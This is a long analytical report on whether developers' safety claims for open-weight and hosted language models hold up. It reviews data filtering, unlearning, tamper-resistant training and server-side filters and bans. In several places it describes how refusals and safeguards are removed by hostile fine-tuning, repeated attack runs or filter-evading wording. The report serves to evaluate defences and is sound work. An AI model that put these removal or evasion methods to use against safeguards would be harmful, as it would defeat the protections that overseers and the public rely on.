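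Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3 as an example of how to do this, though some of them work for its developer, Z.ai. The company's restrictions ended after two weeks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts them with the lasting restrictions at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting security flaws.

Even a short interval can be useful for testing. Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3's weights about eleven days after launching the model, which gave two governments enough time to publish an assessment while the company could still change its mind. A short interval is much less useful for repairs. AISI considers even the gap of 4 to 7 months between closed and open models a short window for defenders to prepare, and two weeks is unlikely to be enough to patch thousands of flaws. But Thinking Machines argues that the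 stages have to move quickly, or defenders will be learning from a model that others have already overtaken.

A trial period without incidents is weak evidence that the weights are safe to publish. The provider can monitor and ban users during the trial, so a criminal who knows that the weights will be published has good reason to wait. Tests of the stripped model are more informative, as is a count of how many flaws found during the trial have since been fixed. A staged release reduces risk only if a bad result would stop the last stage, and stopping is harder for a company that has already announced when it will publish the weights.

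## Claims that the model never learned the dangerous material

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place, which is why the refusals can be removed so cheaply. A developer can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, usually by deleting documents on the subject from the training data. If someone strips the refusals from such a model, it will try to answer dangerous requests but lack the knowledge to help.

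A few examples can undo a model's refusals, but they can't teach it a field of science it never learned. For that, an attacker needs suitable material, the skill to run a longer training job and enough computing power to finish it. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describe careful filtering of training data as "currently the safeguard hardest to strip out after release". This compares filtering only with other safeguards, most of which are very easy to strip out.

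### What the developer has to show

This is a kind of inability argument, and it has to hold up against someone who tries to fill the gap. Let S(r, d) be the model's score on dangerous tasks, with its refusals removed, after an attacker has done an amount r of retraining and supplied documents or tools d. If τ is the score that would be worrying, the developer is claiming that

S(r, d) < τ for every r up to R, and for every d the attacker could get.

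If the claim allows no retraining and no documents, it means that the capability is absent, so even the model's best attempts are poor. If it allows retraining up to R, it means that the capability stays absent after that amount of hostile training. The developer should state R in both dollars and tokens (the word fragments in which models read text) and describe the training material. If the claim allows documents d, it means that nobody can fill the gap by pasting a scientific paper into the prompt or connecting the model to a search engine.

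A list of deleted documents doesn't show that a model never learned the dangerous material, because the model can learn from what the filter missed. Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that GPT-2 learned basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. To support the claim, the developer has to test the finished model.

### The Deep Ignorance experiment

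O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested all three parts of the claim in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text, and varied how strictly they filtered out material related to biological weapons. The models were otherwise alike, so any difference in their knowledge should come from the filtering.

The filter had two stages. A simple program searched each document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. About 92% of the pre-training documents passed this check. A small classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, then selected which of the rest to delete. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing power as training the model. The strictest version skipped the classifier and deleted everything the blocklist caught, or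 8.4% of the pre-training documents.

A model that always chose the longest answer would score 46% on the usual test, the biology part of WMDP. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model judged each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. They showed no apparent loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

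The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing material by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about hazardous biology. Safeguards that other researchers had added after training typically failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much hostile training as the best alternative in the study. In a test relevant to ordinary customers, fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid the alternative safeguards but didn't improve the filtered models' knowledge of hazardous biology.

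The claim failed when the researchers put documents in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with a search tool could look up the same information, so the model may add little in such cases. The questions were also designed to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract. The experiment therefore shows that a filtered model can find a fact in a page of text, but not that it could combine twenty papers into a workable plan. The difference between those abilities may not have mattered much for a small model from 2025. A stronger model could be much better at using what it reads, and the developer of an open-weight model can't control what people give it.

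The models were also weak. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered version reached 50% on the ordinary WMDP biology test, and they didn't train any of them to hold a conversation. The tests covered factual knowledge, not laboratory skill.

### How much retraining it takes to undo filtering

Three studies from 2026 followed up on this work, each measuring how well filtering works as models grow. None repeated the experiment on a much larger language model.

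Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They compared deleting whole documents with deleting individual tokens, which removes the medical passages from a useful article and keeps the rest. With token deletion, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Deleting whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computing power. Both methods worked better on larger models.

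*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) also used medicine, with models of up to about 1 billion parameters. It combined filtering with active suppression by following every 50 ordinary training steps with one that made the model worse at predicting some of the deleted documents.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) studied models that read protein sequences instead of human language. Biologists use such models to predict, for instance, how a mutation will affect a protein, and the same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus. The researchers deleted viral proteins from the training data. The filtered models were worse at viral proteins, by a margin that grew with model size, but about as good at other proteins. The table shows how much retraining undid the filtering in each study.

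| Study | Largest model (parameters) | Deleted material | Retraining | How the researchers measured recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Hazardous biology | Withstood up to 305 million tokens | Multiple-choice questions |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medicine | 13 times as many tokens as after a method that removes knowledge once training is over | Predicting medical text |
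| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Medicine | 0.1 million tokens after filtering alone, 2.1 million with suppression | Predicting medical text |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Viral proteins | $47 to $79 of computing | Predicting viral protein sequences |

Filtering looks about 3,000 times as durable in *Deep Ignorance* as in *DETER*. Part of the difference comes from the size of the original training runs, since the gap shrinks to a factor of about 110 when retraining is measured as a share of each model's original training tokens. Much of the rest probably comes from how the papers measured durability. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, which takes far less training than learning enough facts to pass an exam. After a much longer attack, the models that Glarou and Jaggi trained with suppression still did worse on medical questions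 than those they trained with filtering alone. A developer who reports how much retraining a model withstood therefore has to say what the model still couldn't do afterwards.

The computing needed to undo even the most favorable result is cheap. Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, estimate that one of the long fine-tuning runs in *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and colleagues, would cost about $50. They read that experiment as showing how much training restores the lost performance, whereas O'Brien and colleagues present it as showing how much training the models resisted. O'Brien and colleagues also accept that anyone who can run 100 fine-tuning steps can probably run several thousand more.

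The training material may be an attacker's main expense. WMDP's questions and documents cost over $200,000 to produce, and they are fairly harmless. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and expert help to assemble something comparable, and that truly dangerous material would be harder to compile. This is plausible but untested, since nobody knows how good the material has to be. The cost also depends on the subject. Everything the protein researchers had deleted could be downloaded from public databases, so their estimate of under $80 is close to the full cost for someone who already knows how to train a model.

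A filtered model can regain some of the missing ability without seeing any of the deleted material. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their largest filtered model only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which closed 63% of the original gap in predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. An unfiltered model given the same training also improved and stayed ahead, so the filtering still made a difference. But a developer who tests only retraining on the filtered subject could miss how much ability people recover through legitimate work in a related one.

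Filtering's side effects also fall mostly on neighbouring subjects. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest models, filtering out medicine made the models noticeably worse at biology but barely affected other subjects. A developer who reports no loss of general ability should therefore also report results for the closest legitimate field, where the most affected customers are likely to work.

### Why gpt-oss seemed to lose nothing

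OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss seems to contradict these results. The company filtered hazardous material out of the pre-training data and cut its use of several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues expected this to make gpt-oss worse at biology than o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model with similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut this way. After they removed both models' refusals, the two scored about the same on biology tests.

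The most likely explanation is that halving a subject is very different from deleting it. As a rough illustration, suppose a model's score rises by b points every time the amount of relevant training data D doubles:

score = a + b log₂ D.

Halving the data then lowers the score by b points, and deleting 99.9% of it lowers the score by about 10b, because log₂ 1,000 is roughly 10. If b is 3, halving the data lowers the score by 3 points, which tests with margins of error several points wide could easily miss, while the larger cut lowers it by 30. Real learning curves are less regular, but a mild cut could still go undetected while a severe one left a model guessing.

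The experiments also differ in quality. O'Brien and colleagues trained matching models with and without the filter. OpenAI compared two separate products, which could differ in many ways besides their biology data, so something else could have cancelled out an effect of the cut. The comparison is also mainly evidence about halving the biology data, since that is the difference Wallace and colleagues describe between the two models.

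A third possible explanation, more worrying for filtering, is that gpt-oss made up for missing knowledge by reasoning. It is much larger than any model in the filtering experiments, and it can reason at length before answering. Some of OpenAI's tests asked models to plan or to find mistakes in laboratory work. A strong general reasoner might do well on those tests with few specialised facts, but it would do worse on an exam about specific findings. OpenAI's data can't distinguish this explanation from the other two.

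Wallace and colleagues found the same result mildly reassuring, because if halving the biology data did little harm, an attacker who trains the model on more biology text may gain little. The formula partly supports this, since adding back the missing half adds only b points. This helps a developer argue that further training would gain an attacker little, but it doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge. For gpt-oss, claiming that it did, based on the data cuts alone, would have been wrong, or at least unsupported.

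### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI tried the same approach with hacking in Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026, planning to publish the weights by 4 November. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting security flaws as the company added training on top of Kimi K3. Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related documents in the general training data and security exercises in the reinforcement learning tasks. It removed both before the open release but kept ordinary programming tasks.

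Moonshot then did something few developers do, and published results with and without the cuts. Its in-house test uses recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has to make the program run code of the model's choice. It gets three attempts at each task. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the scores, which all come from Moonshot:

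| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

These percentages exactly match 7, 17, 18 and 19 successes out of 21. If the test has only 21 tasks, the cuts lowered the model's score by two tasks, which could easily be chance. The rise from Kimi K3 to the released model would be ten tasks, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

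The cuts don't support a claim that Kimi K3.1 Pro can't write exploits. It solves four-fifths of the tasks in a fairly realistic test, and it is much better at them than the model it replaced. Moonshot also couldn't say that the model had never learned the subject, because the cuts applied to the later stages of training, and Kimi K3, on which the new model is built, could already solve a third of the tasks.

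Moonshot made a narrower claim about marginal risk. ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the company wants to avoid publishing weights that would push forward "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Maier adds that, according to Moonshot, the model trails closed models that had been public for at least three months. An open rival's slightly higher score on the same test gives the claim some support. But the claim would have been nearly as true without the cuts to the model's hacking ability, if the uncut version also trailed the closed models.

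Nobody appears to have published a test of how easily the missing skill returns. FAR.AI's work on Kimi K3.1 Pro measured whether the model would comply with harmful requests, and Moonshot compared two versions of the model without trying to retrain the weaker one. The evidence is mixed. The uncut version shows that the same starting model can reach 90.5% with security data, at least when a company with Moonshot's resources trains it, but OpenAI's attempt to train gpt-oss further in hacking achieved very little. A useful test would fine-tune the released weights on public security exercises and report the cost of reaching 90.5%. The result would matter less than the 81% that anyone with the weights already gets without further training, because the gap is so small.

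### Why biology is easier to leave out than hacking

Much of the dangerous knowledge in biology consists of specific findings, such as what happened in a particular experiment or which of several plausible methods works. These findings appear in a small part of the scientific literature, and a model that wasn't trained on them can't always infer them. A filter can find many of the relevant documents by their vocabulary.

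Hacking has no such clear border with legitimate work. An exploit is a program, and finding a flaw takes the same understanding of code as fixing it. The uncut Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 57 percentage points higher than Kimi K3, and 48 points of that gain remained after Moonshot removed the security material it could find. Some of the remaining gain may come from material the company missed, but most of the improvement probably came from getting better at programming in general. Removing programming from the training data would solve the problem, but few people would want the resulting product.

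Poor reliability over long tasks may limit what these models can do in an attack more than missing knowledge does. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributes Kimi K3's remaining gap to the best closed models mostly to weaker reliability, such as in recovering from setbacks and keeping a plan coherent. Basic security knowledge appeared to matter less. Developers train models to be reliable for all kinds of office and programming work, so they can't remove that ability by filtering out security material.

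The contrast isn't absolute. Some hacking depends on obscure facts about one piece of software, and a good deal of laboratory troubleshooting is general reasoning. Different areas of biology also shouldn't be treated alike. The protein models learn patterns across many sequences, and part of what they learned from harmless proteins carried over to viral ones.

Filtering works worst when the danger comes from a model's tendencies rather than its knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues compared their results with other researchers' experiments with filtering out toxic text, and found that this filtering didn't consistently make models more resistant to hostile fine-tuning. They suspect that filtering can remove precise knowledge but not a tendency such as insulting people, which needs no special facts. A developer who filters abusive text might still improve the model's default behaviour, but shouldn't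 claim that the model is incapable of abuse.

### Whether a stronger model could work out what was missing

The main objection to relying on filtering, which Rathi and Radford raise themselves, is that it may stop working on the most capable models, where it is needed most. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, or from a handful that a user supplies through a search tool. It might also use ordinary chemistry and biology to work out dangerous information that was not in its training data.

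In both the medical and the protein experiments, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size, because the unfiltered models improved faster on the deleted subject. In the protein experiments, the cost of recovering the deleted knowledge also rose, from almost nothing for the smallest models to as much as $79 for the largest. But all these models are small by the standards of 2026. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and none of the filtered models could reason through a long problem. Rathi and Radford think the trend could reverse at some size, and experiments that stop at 6.9 billion parameters can't rule that out.

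A model that knows chemistry may be able to derive some of what was filtered out of its training data, but not the result of an experiment whose outcome would have surprised experts. Filtering should therefore work best for facts that people could only have discovered in a laboratory. To check this for a strong model, a developer could test it separately on questions that experts consider derivable and on those they don't. If the filtered model did well on the derivable questions, the developer would know that filtering had protected only part of the subject.

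Rathi and Radford argue that filtering would stay useful even if strong models could fill the gaps, because a model that has to work out dangerous knowledge must do so at length in its written reasoning. That gives a monitoring system much more text to check. This is a good argument for a company that runs the model on its own servers, but someone who has downloaded the weights can let the model reason at any length without monitoring.

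## Claims that the safeguards themselves resist removal

A developer whose finished model has learned dangerous material can try to make the model's safeguards hard to remove, a property known as tamper resistance, rather than filter the training data and start again. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) accepts that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim is to make removal expensive. A safeguard that costs 20 cents to remove only sets the model's default behaviour, whereas one that cost $10 million to remove would be a security boundary against almost everyone.

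### What unlearning removes

Unlearning means training a finished model to lose specific knowledge, such as hazardous biology, while keeping the rest. If it worked fully, an attacker would have to teach the model the subject from scratch, as with a model whose training data had been filtered to exclude it.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that much of the research under this name does something else. In their definition, the developer names a part F of the training data D that the model should forget. Let Θ′ be the model after unlearning and Θ* a model trained from scratch on D without F. Unlearning succeeds if

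distance(Θ′, Θ*) ≤ τ,

where the distance might compare the two models' answers and τ is a tolerance. Safety researchers rarely make this comparison. They usually check whether the model's score has fallen on WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, but the score would also fall if training had merely suppressed the answers. Yoon and colleagues point out that suppressed knowledge can return after a little more fine-tuning. Even routine compression can bring some of it back.

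Their definition requires more than a safety claim needs. Nobody can list exactly which documents make up a dangerous subject, and a developer worried about misuse only has to show that recovering the knowledge is expensive. But the choice of word still matters, because someone who reads that a developer "removed" the knowledge will assume that an attacker has to find the missing material, when the attacker may need only the model.

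### Rehearsing attacks during training

Ordinary safety training adjusts how a model behaves with its current weights. Tamper-resistant training also takes account of how the model would behave after an attack. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, developed an early version called TAR. In each round, the training program simulates short hostile fine-tuning runs and measures how well the safeguard survives. It then adjusts the original weights so that similar attacks would achieve less. If θ is the weights and a(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack a, the program looks for the θ that minimises

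λ · average of H(a(θ)) + μ · U(θ).

H measures the danger after an attack, U measures the loss of ordinary ability, and λ and μ set their weights. Without U, the program could succeed by ruining the model, since a model that produces only noise is useless to attackers too.

Tamirisa and colleagues used their method, TAR, to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model against simulated 64-step attacks over 750 rounds. They then tested it against 26 attacks, which ran for 500 steps by default. Afterwards, the model averaged 35% on hazardous biology questions, compared with 61% to 66% for models with other defences and 25% for guessing. Training with TAR also lowered the model's general knowledge score from 67% to 55%. TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After tampering, harmful prompts succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 73% for a model with ordinary refusal training. The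 researchers assumed an attacker with limited computing power, and they reported that some kinds of fine-tuning still defeated the defence.

### How small changes to the test reversed the verdict

Later that year, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) re-examined TAR and another defence, RepNoise. RepNoise trains a model so that its internal calculations about harmful questions resemble random noise. Its developers had reported that a protected Llama 2 model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The developers of both defences had specified which attackers their defence should withstand, and the new tests mostly stayed within those limits.

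Repeating the tests was enough to change the results. The original RepNoise test always presented the training examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran the test five times. At two of the three training speeds, the worst run left the model about as harmful as one with no defence. They also repeated three attacks on TAR. In the original tests, two had failed and the third had raised the biology score to about 45%. The best of five new runs of each attack raised it above 60%, close to the score of the unprotected model.

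An attacker can discard failed runs and keep the one that works. If each run costs c and succeeds with probability p, the expected cost of a success is c/p. A defence that holds in four runs out of five therefore makes removal only five times as expensive on average.

The training software and small differences in its settings also changed how reliably the attacks worked. Even before any attack, the first TAR model's biology score rose from about 25% to over 45% when the researchers changed the format of the questions and the way they read the answers. TAR's developers released a version that corrected this weakness, but it often gave nonsensical answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" It scored 5% on a test of school mathematics, compared with 74% for the original Llama model.

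Fine-tuning on data unrelated to the dangerous material restored much of the lost ability in both defended models. Qi and colleagues infer that the models had kept the knowledge. This is most convincing for RepNoise, where 100 harmless examples were enough, since so few could hardly have taught the model anything. The TAR model was retrained for much longer, which might have taught it some related skills, as happened with the filtered protein models.

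TAR's developers have since scaled back their claim. Qi and colleagues quote an early version of the paper as claiming resistance to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, whereas a later version claims resistance to hundreds of steps.

### Tests of newer defences

The 2026 tests covered more defences, with much the same result. *TamperBench* reports the results of nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, five of them with built-in defences. For each combination of attack and model, the researchers ran 40 trials and selected the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. Without that limit, some attacks produced models that complied readily but had lost much of their ability, including one whose score on the knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%.

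The researchers graded answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how fully and convincingly the model complied. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. TAR lowered the worst result by 0.12, but the defended model scored 18% for general knowledge before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended one. They also rebuilt seven defences and applied them to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while leaving the model useful.

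These rebuilt defences used their developers' default settings, which might have put them at a disadvantage, so the researchers tuned two of them against a weak attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. Tuning one defence cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on another. Against a full-strength attack, the score was at least 0.82 whatever the settings. Most of the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, but in smaller trials, undefended models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were just as easy to alter.

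Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, offer a mathematical reason to expect such failures. Domenic Rosati had also led the work on RepNoise. Under idealised conditions, the number of steps an attacker needs is roughly

N ≈ √(2Ld²/ε).

Here L measures how sharply the training error curves as the weights change, d is how far the weights have to move, and ε is the error the attacker will accept. A defender can't do much about d, because a finished model is usually already close to what the attacker wants, so the remaining option is to raise L. Rosati's team built a defence that raises L enormously while barely changing the model's answers. At sufficient strength, it made ordinary fine-tuning fail at every learning rate they tried.

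Rosati and colleagues then proved that a knowledgeable attacker can undo the defence. If the defence inflates a key quantity in the weights to M, an attacker who trains a model k times as large can reduce it to M^(1/k). For example, if M is one million and k is 3, the quantity falls to 100. In an experiment on a small model, making the defence 100 times stronger raised the size of the model the attacker had to train from about 4 times the protected model's size to about 10 times. The defender's gains therefore shrink quickly as the defence gets stronger. The proof covers only defences that work by slowing training down, but they think this is a broad class. Their own defence also blocks harmless fine-tuning, which is one of the main reasons to publish weights.

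### What an honest durability claim contains

Qi and colleagues advise developers to limit their claims to attackers they specify, as manufacturers of safes do. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, so a buyer doesn't expect it to hold forever.

A developer should likewise list the kinds of change it tested. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that safeguards designed to resist hostile fine-tuning can remain weak against kinds of tampering that require fewer resources. A developer that tested only fine-tuning should therefore state that its claim covers only fine-tuning.

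The claim should also state the attacker's budget, preferably in dollars and hours of skilled work. Researchers usually count training steps, but a step can involve more or less text and larger or smaller changes to the weights. The filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* withstood 10,000 steps in its developers' tests, but in a comparison by Rosati and colleagues, it passed 60% on the biology test after about 126 steps at the fastest training speed. None of the other earlier defences lasted as long at that speed. Differences in the two teams' training material and settings probably explain much of the gap, and readers can't work out the cost of removal from either step count.

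A few failed attacks prove little, so the number of runs matters. If five independent runs of an attack all fail, its true chance of success could still be as high as 45% at 95% confidence. After 40 failures, the upper limit is about 7%. Developers should also report the worst result, since an average can hide it. Of the 28 attacks in the early TAR paper, 20 were variations of one approach on the same data, and only two were of a kind that largely broke the defence. If 26 attacks left a model at 25% and two raised it to 65%, the average would be only 28%.

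Readers also need to know how much the safeguard reduces the model's usefulness. *TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) multiplies a model's safety by its general ability at regular intervals during an attack, so a model can't score high by becoming useless. The TAR model came last of eleven. It averaged about 8% on dangerous biology questions, well below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer. However, the combined score is a poor measure of the defence alone, because an undefended model with good general ability came first.

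Developers should say whether independent testers tried to remove the safeguard, and what happened. Casper and colleagues found that developers often report that their safeguards withstand thousands or tens of thousands of examples or steps of hostile fine-tuning. When other researchers test these safeguards, the best withstand only several hundred steps.

A badly worded claim might read:

> Our model has tamper-resistant safeguards that prevent bad actors from restoring dangerous knowledge.

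It names no attacker and no test, so nobody could show that it was false except by breaking the model, and perhaps not even then. A better version, with invented figures, would be:

> We tried to restore hazardous biology knowledge with six kinds of fine-tuning. We ran each 40 times and spent up to $5,000 per kind, including training data. The best run raised the score from 26% to 38%; without the safeguard, the model scores 70%. An outside team with the same budget reached 45%. The safeguard lowers scores in ordinary biology by 4 points and in coding by 1. We did not test other kinds of tampering and make no claim about them.

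The second claim is less impressive, and the outside team's result is somewhat embarrassing for the developer. But a customer could use the claim, and another laboratory could check it.

### How much a higher cost is worth

People who work on these defences can reply that a safeguard doesn't have to stop everyone. Many would-be attackers have little money or patience, and a safeguard that takes a week and $5,000 to remove might put most of them off. It could also keep customers from removing it by accident. Rosati and colleagues consider their defence useful for that purpose, and the results of the weak attack in *TamperBench* are some evidence that tuned defences can help when only a little harmful data is in the training set.

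The argument is reasonable, but current defences may not raise the cost nearly that much. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They are unsure whether obtaining suitable training data would delay attackers longer. Rosati and colleagues add that even requiring a substantial training budget would deter only attackers with few skills and resources, not a state.

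With open weights, the safeguard's deterrence lasts only until somebody shares a stripped copy. That delay might be useful if it lasts a year, but it hardly matters if it lasts a weekend.

Most published tests measure how quickly researchers can remove a safeguard, so they don't show how many attackers it would deter. A controlled trial would be more informative. Researchers could give people with different levels of skill the same budget and either a protected or an unprotected model, then record how many succeeded and how much time and money they used, including on failed runs and finding data. If beginners failed but experienced programmers finished in an afternoon, the developer could claim that the safeguard deters beginners, as long as no copy without the safeguard was in circulation.

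Researchers could measure the delay by comparing how long a working stripped copy takes to appear online for a protected model and for an unprotected model of similar ability and popularity. They would have to test each copy instead of relying on its tag. They would also need to find out what people do after giving up on stripping the protected model. If most switch to an equally capable model without the defence, the developer has protected its own model but prevented very little harm.

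## What a provider can claim while it keeps the weights

A provider that keeps its model's weights depends less on making refusals hard to remove, because every request and answer passes through its computers, where it can run other safeguards that customers can't reach. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* explains that the company's filters act as a barrier against harmful output but don't directly influence how the model behaves. Such a filter keeps working after someone has used prompts or further training to stop the model from refusing.

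### Safeguards around the model

Besides using filters, monitoring and account bans, a hosted service can check its customers' identities. The value of each measure depends on the others. Suppose an attacker has removed a model's refusals completely, and the filters catch 98% of harmful exchanges. With no other safeguard, 300 attempts would almost certainly produce at least one harmful answer:

1 − 0.98³⁰⁰ ≈ 99.8%.

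If the provider bans an account at its fifth blocked request, the chance of getting a harmful answer before the ban falls to 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. The attacker would use up about ten accounts, on average, to get one harmful answer. That is a trivial obstacle if opening an account takes only an email address, but a serious one if each account needs a different verified identity.

The calculation assumes that the filters' mistakes are independent, which makes the provider's safeguards look stronger than they are. An attacker who finds a wording that the filters consistently miss can reuse it without triggering a ban.

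The provider's claim is therefore about the whole service. *Safety Cases* called this a control argument. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) uses the same term for a case that relies on safeguards because the model already has dangerous capabilities.

Keeping the weights doesn't by itself provide those safeguards. Moonshot AI's hosted service, for example, let Kimi K3 attempt the attacks in the British and American government tests. Google Cloud recommends relying on Gemini's default safety only in workflows "where no malicious input is expected", and warns that motivated attackers may still jailbreak the model.

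Bans are harder to apply when the customer is a business with thousands of users, because closing its account would punish all of them for one person's behaviour. In November 2026, Google Cloud began letting such businesses attach an anonymous label to each user's requests so that it can trace violations to an individual, according to its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*.

According to Google's *Abuse monitoring*, a violation may lead to an email, temporary usage limits, a suspension or, as a last resort, permanent closure of the account. Google Cloud can keep logged prompts for up to 90 days and let authorised employees review prompts that its systems flag, but for some models it does this only for certain customers. A provider that cites monitoring in a safety claim should say whose use it monitors and how quickly it acts.

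### When customers can fine-tune the model

A fine-tuning API gives customers some control over the weights. In early 2024, Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* listed six large companies that offered such customisation or planned to, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Stanford HAI argued that customisation brings closed models "much closer to open-access models in risk profile". That is true of the models' refusals but less true of the service as a whole, because the provider can still filter a customised model's answers or switch the model off.

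To keep its claim credible, the provider has to screen the training data, test the retrained model and apply its server-side safeguards to that model. Researchers have defeated data screening on several providers' services, so screening alone can't support the claim. Even a perfect screen for harmful examples would miss the harmless data that also weakens refusals. The provider also has to retest its output filters, since a retrained model may phrase harmful answers in new ways.

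Testing the finished model doesn't depend on what the training data looked like. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes an assessment of every fine-tuned model in 13 categories, such as hate, instructions for self-harm and advice on illicit acts. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories failed. None of the 13 is specifically about biological weapons or hacking, which presumably come under illicit acts, so a pass is better evidence about the model's default behaviour than about its resistance to a capable attacker.

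OpenAI is winding down self-serve fine-tuning. It closed the service to organisations new to fine-tuning in May 2026, and existing customers won't be able to start new training jobs from 6 January 2027. Models they have already trained will run until OpenAI retires the base models, which for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will happen on 14 January 2027. A safety claim about custom versions of those two models therefore needs to hold only until then, whereas nobody can set an end date for a downloaded model.

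Google is still expanding its fine-tuning service, and made fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available on 20 November 2026. But its announcements of several newer Gemini 4 models that month don't list fine-tuning as a feature. OpenAI's guide likewise offers supervised fine-tuning only for the GPT-4.1 family, which dates from 2025. Whatever the companies' reasons, a customer who trains away an older model's refusals gains less than one who could do the same to the newest model.

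Some customers only want fewer refusals, which a provider can offer without letting them train the model. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which Google Cloud offers in preview, lets verified organisations use certain Claude models for defensive security work without the default restrictions on dual-use tasks. Google restricts its more permissive cyber versions of Gemini 4 to approved customers. The safety claim for these accounts depends heavily on customer vetting, so testing an ordinary account provides little evidence for it.

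Thinking Machines, by contrast, lets customers of Tinker, the fine-tuning service it launched in 2025, download any version of a model they have saved, according to its product page, *Tinker*. SiliconANGLE (2025) describes the service as a way to make customising models easier. No filter, monitoring or ban applies to a downloaded copy. Under Thinking Machines' *Service Terms of Use* (2026), the company may monitor customers and suspend their accounts but does not have to monitor them, and it disclaims responsibility for the models they create.

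Thinking Machines' *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which covers the company's own models, forbids removing safety measures in order to do something the policy prohibits. This rule might help the company act against a customer it can identify, but it places no technical barrier in the way of a customer who wants to remove them.

Letting customers download the models they fine-tune on Tinker probably adds little risk for now, because many of the models it offers, such as gpt-oss and Qwen, already have public weights. Downloads would add more risk if the original model were unpublished. Thinking Machines suggests hosted fine-tuning as one possible stage before publishing weights, but that stage would restrict access only if customers couldn't download the trained model. A customer or regulator should ask whether they can before accepting any claim about a fine-tuning service.

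### What harmless training does to test results

Most customers fine-tune a model for ordinary reasons, and they may weaken its safeguards without noticing. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) studied this with two small open models from Meta and Mistral AI. They trained each on two general collections of questions and answers that contained nothing about safety, then gave it 440 unsafe requests. Every fine-tuned model fulfilled substantially more of them than its original did.

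The size of the increase depended partly on chance. The researchers repeated each training run five times with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the random parts of training. In the most extreme case, one version of Meta's model fulfilled 73% of the requests and another fulfilled 82%, a difference of about 40 requests. Results also varied when the researchers tested an unchanged model five times, generally more for fine-tuned models than for the originals.

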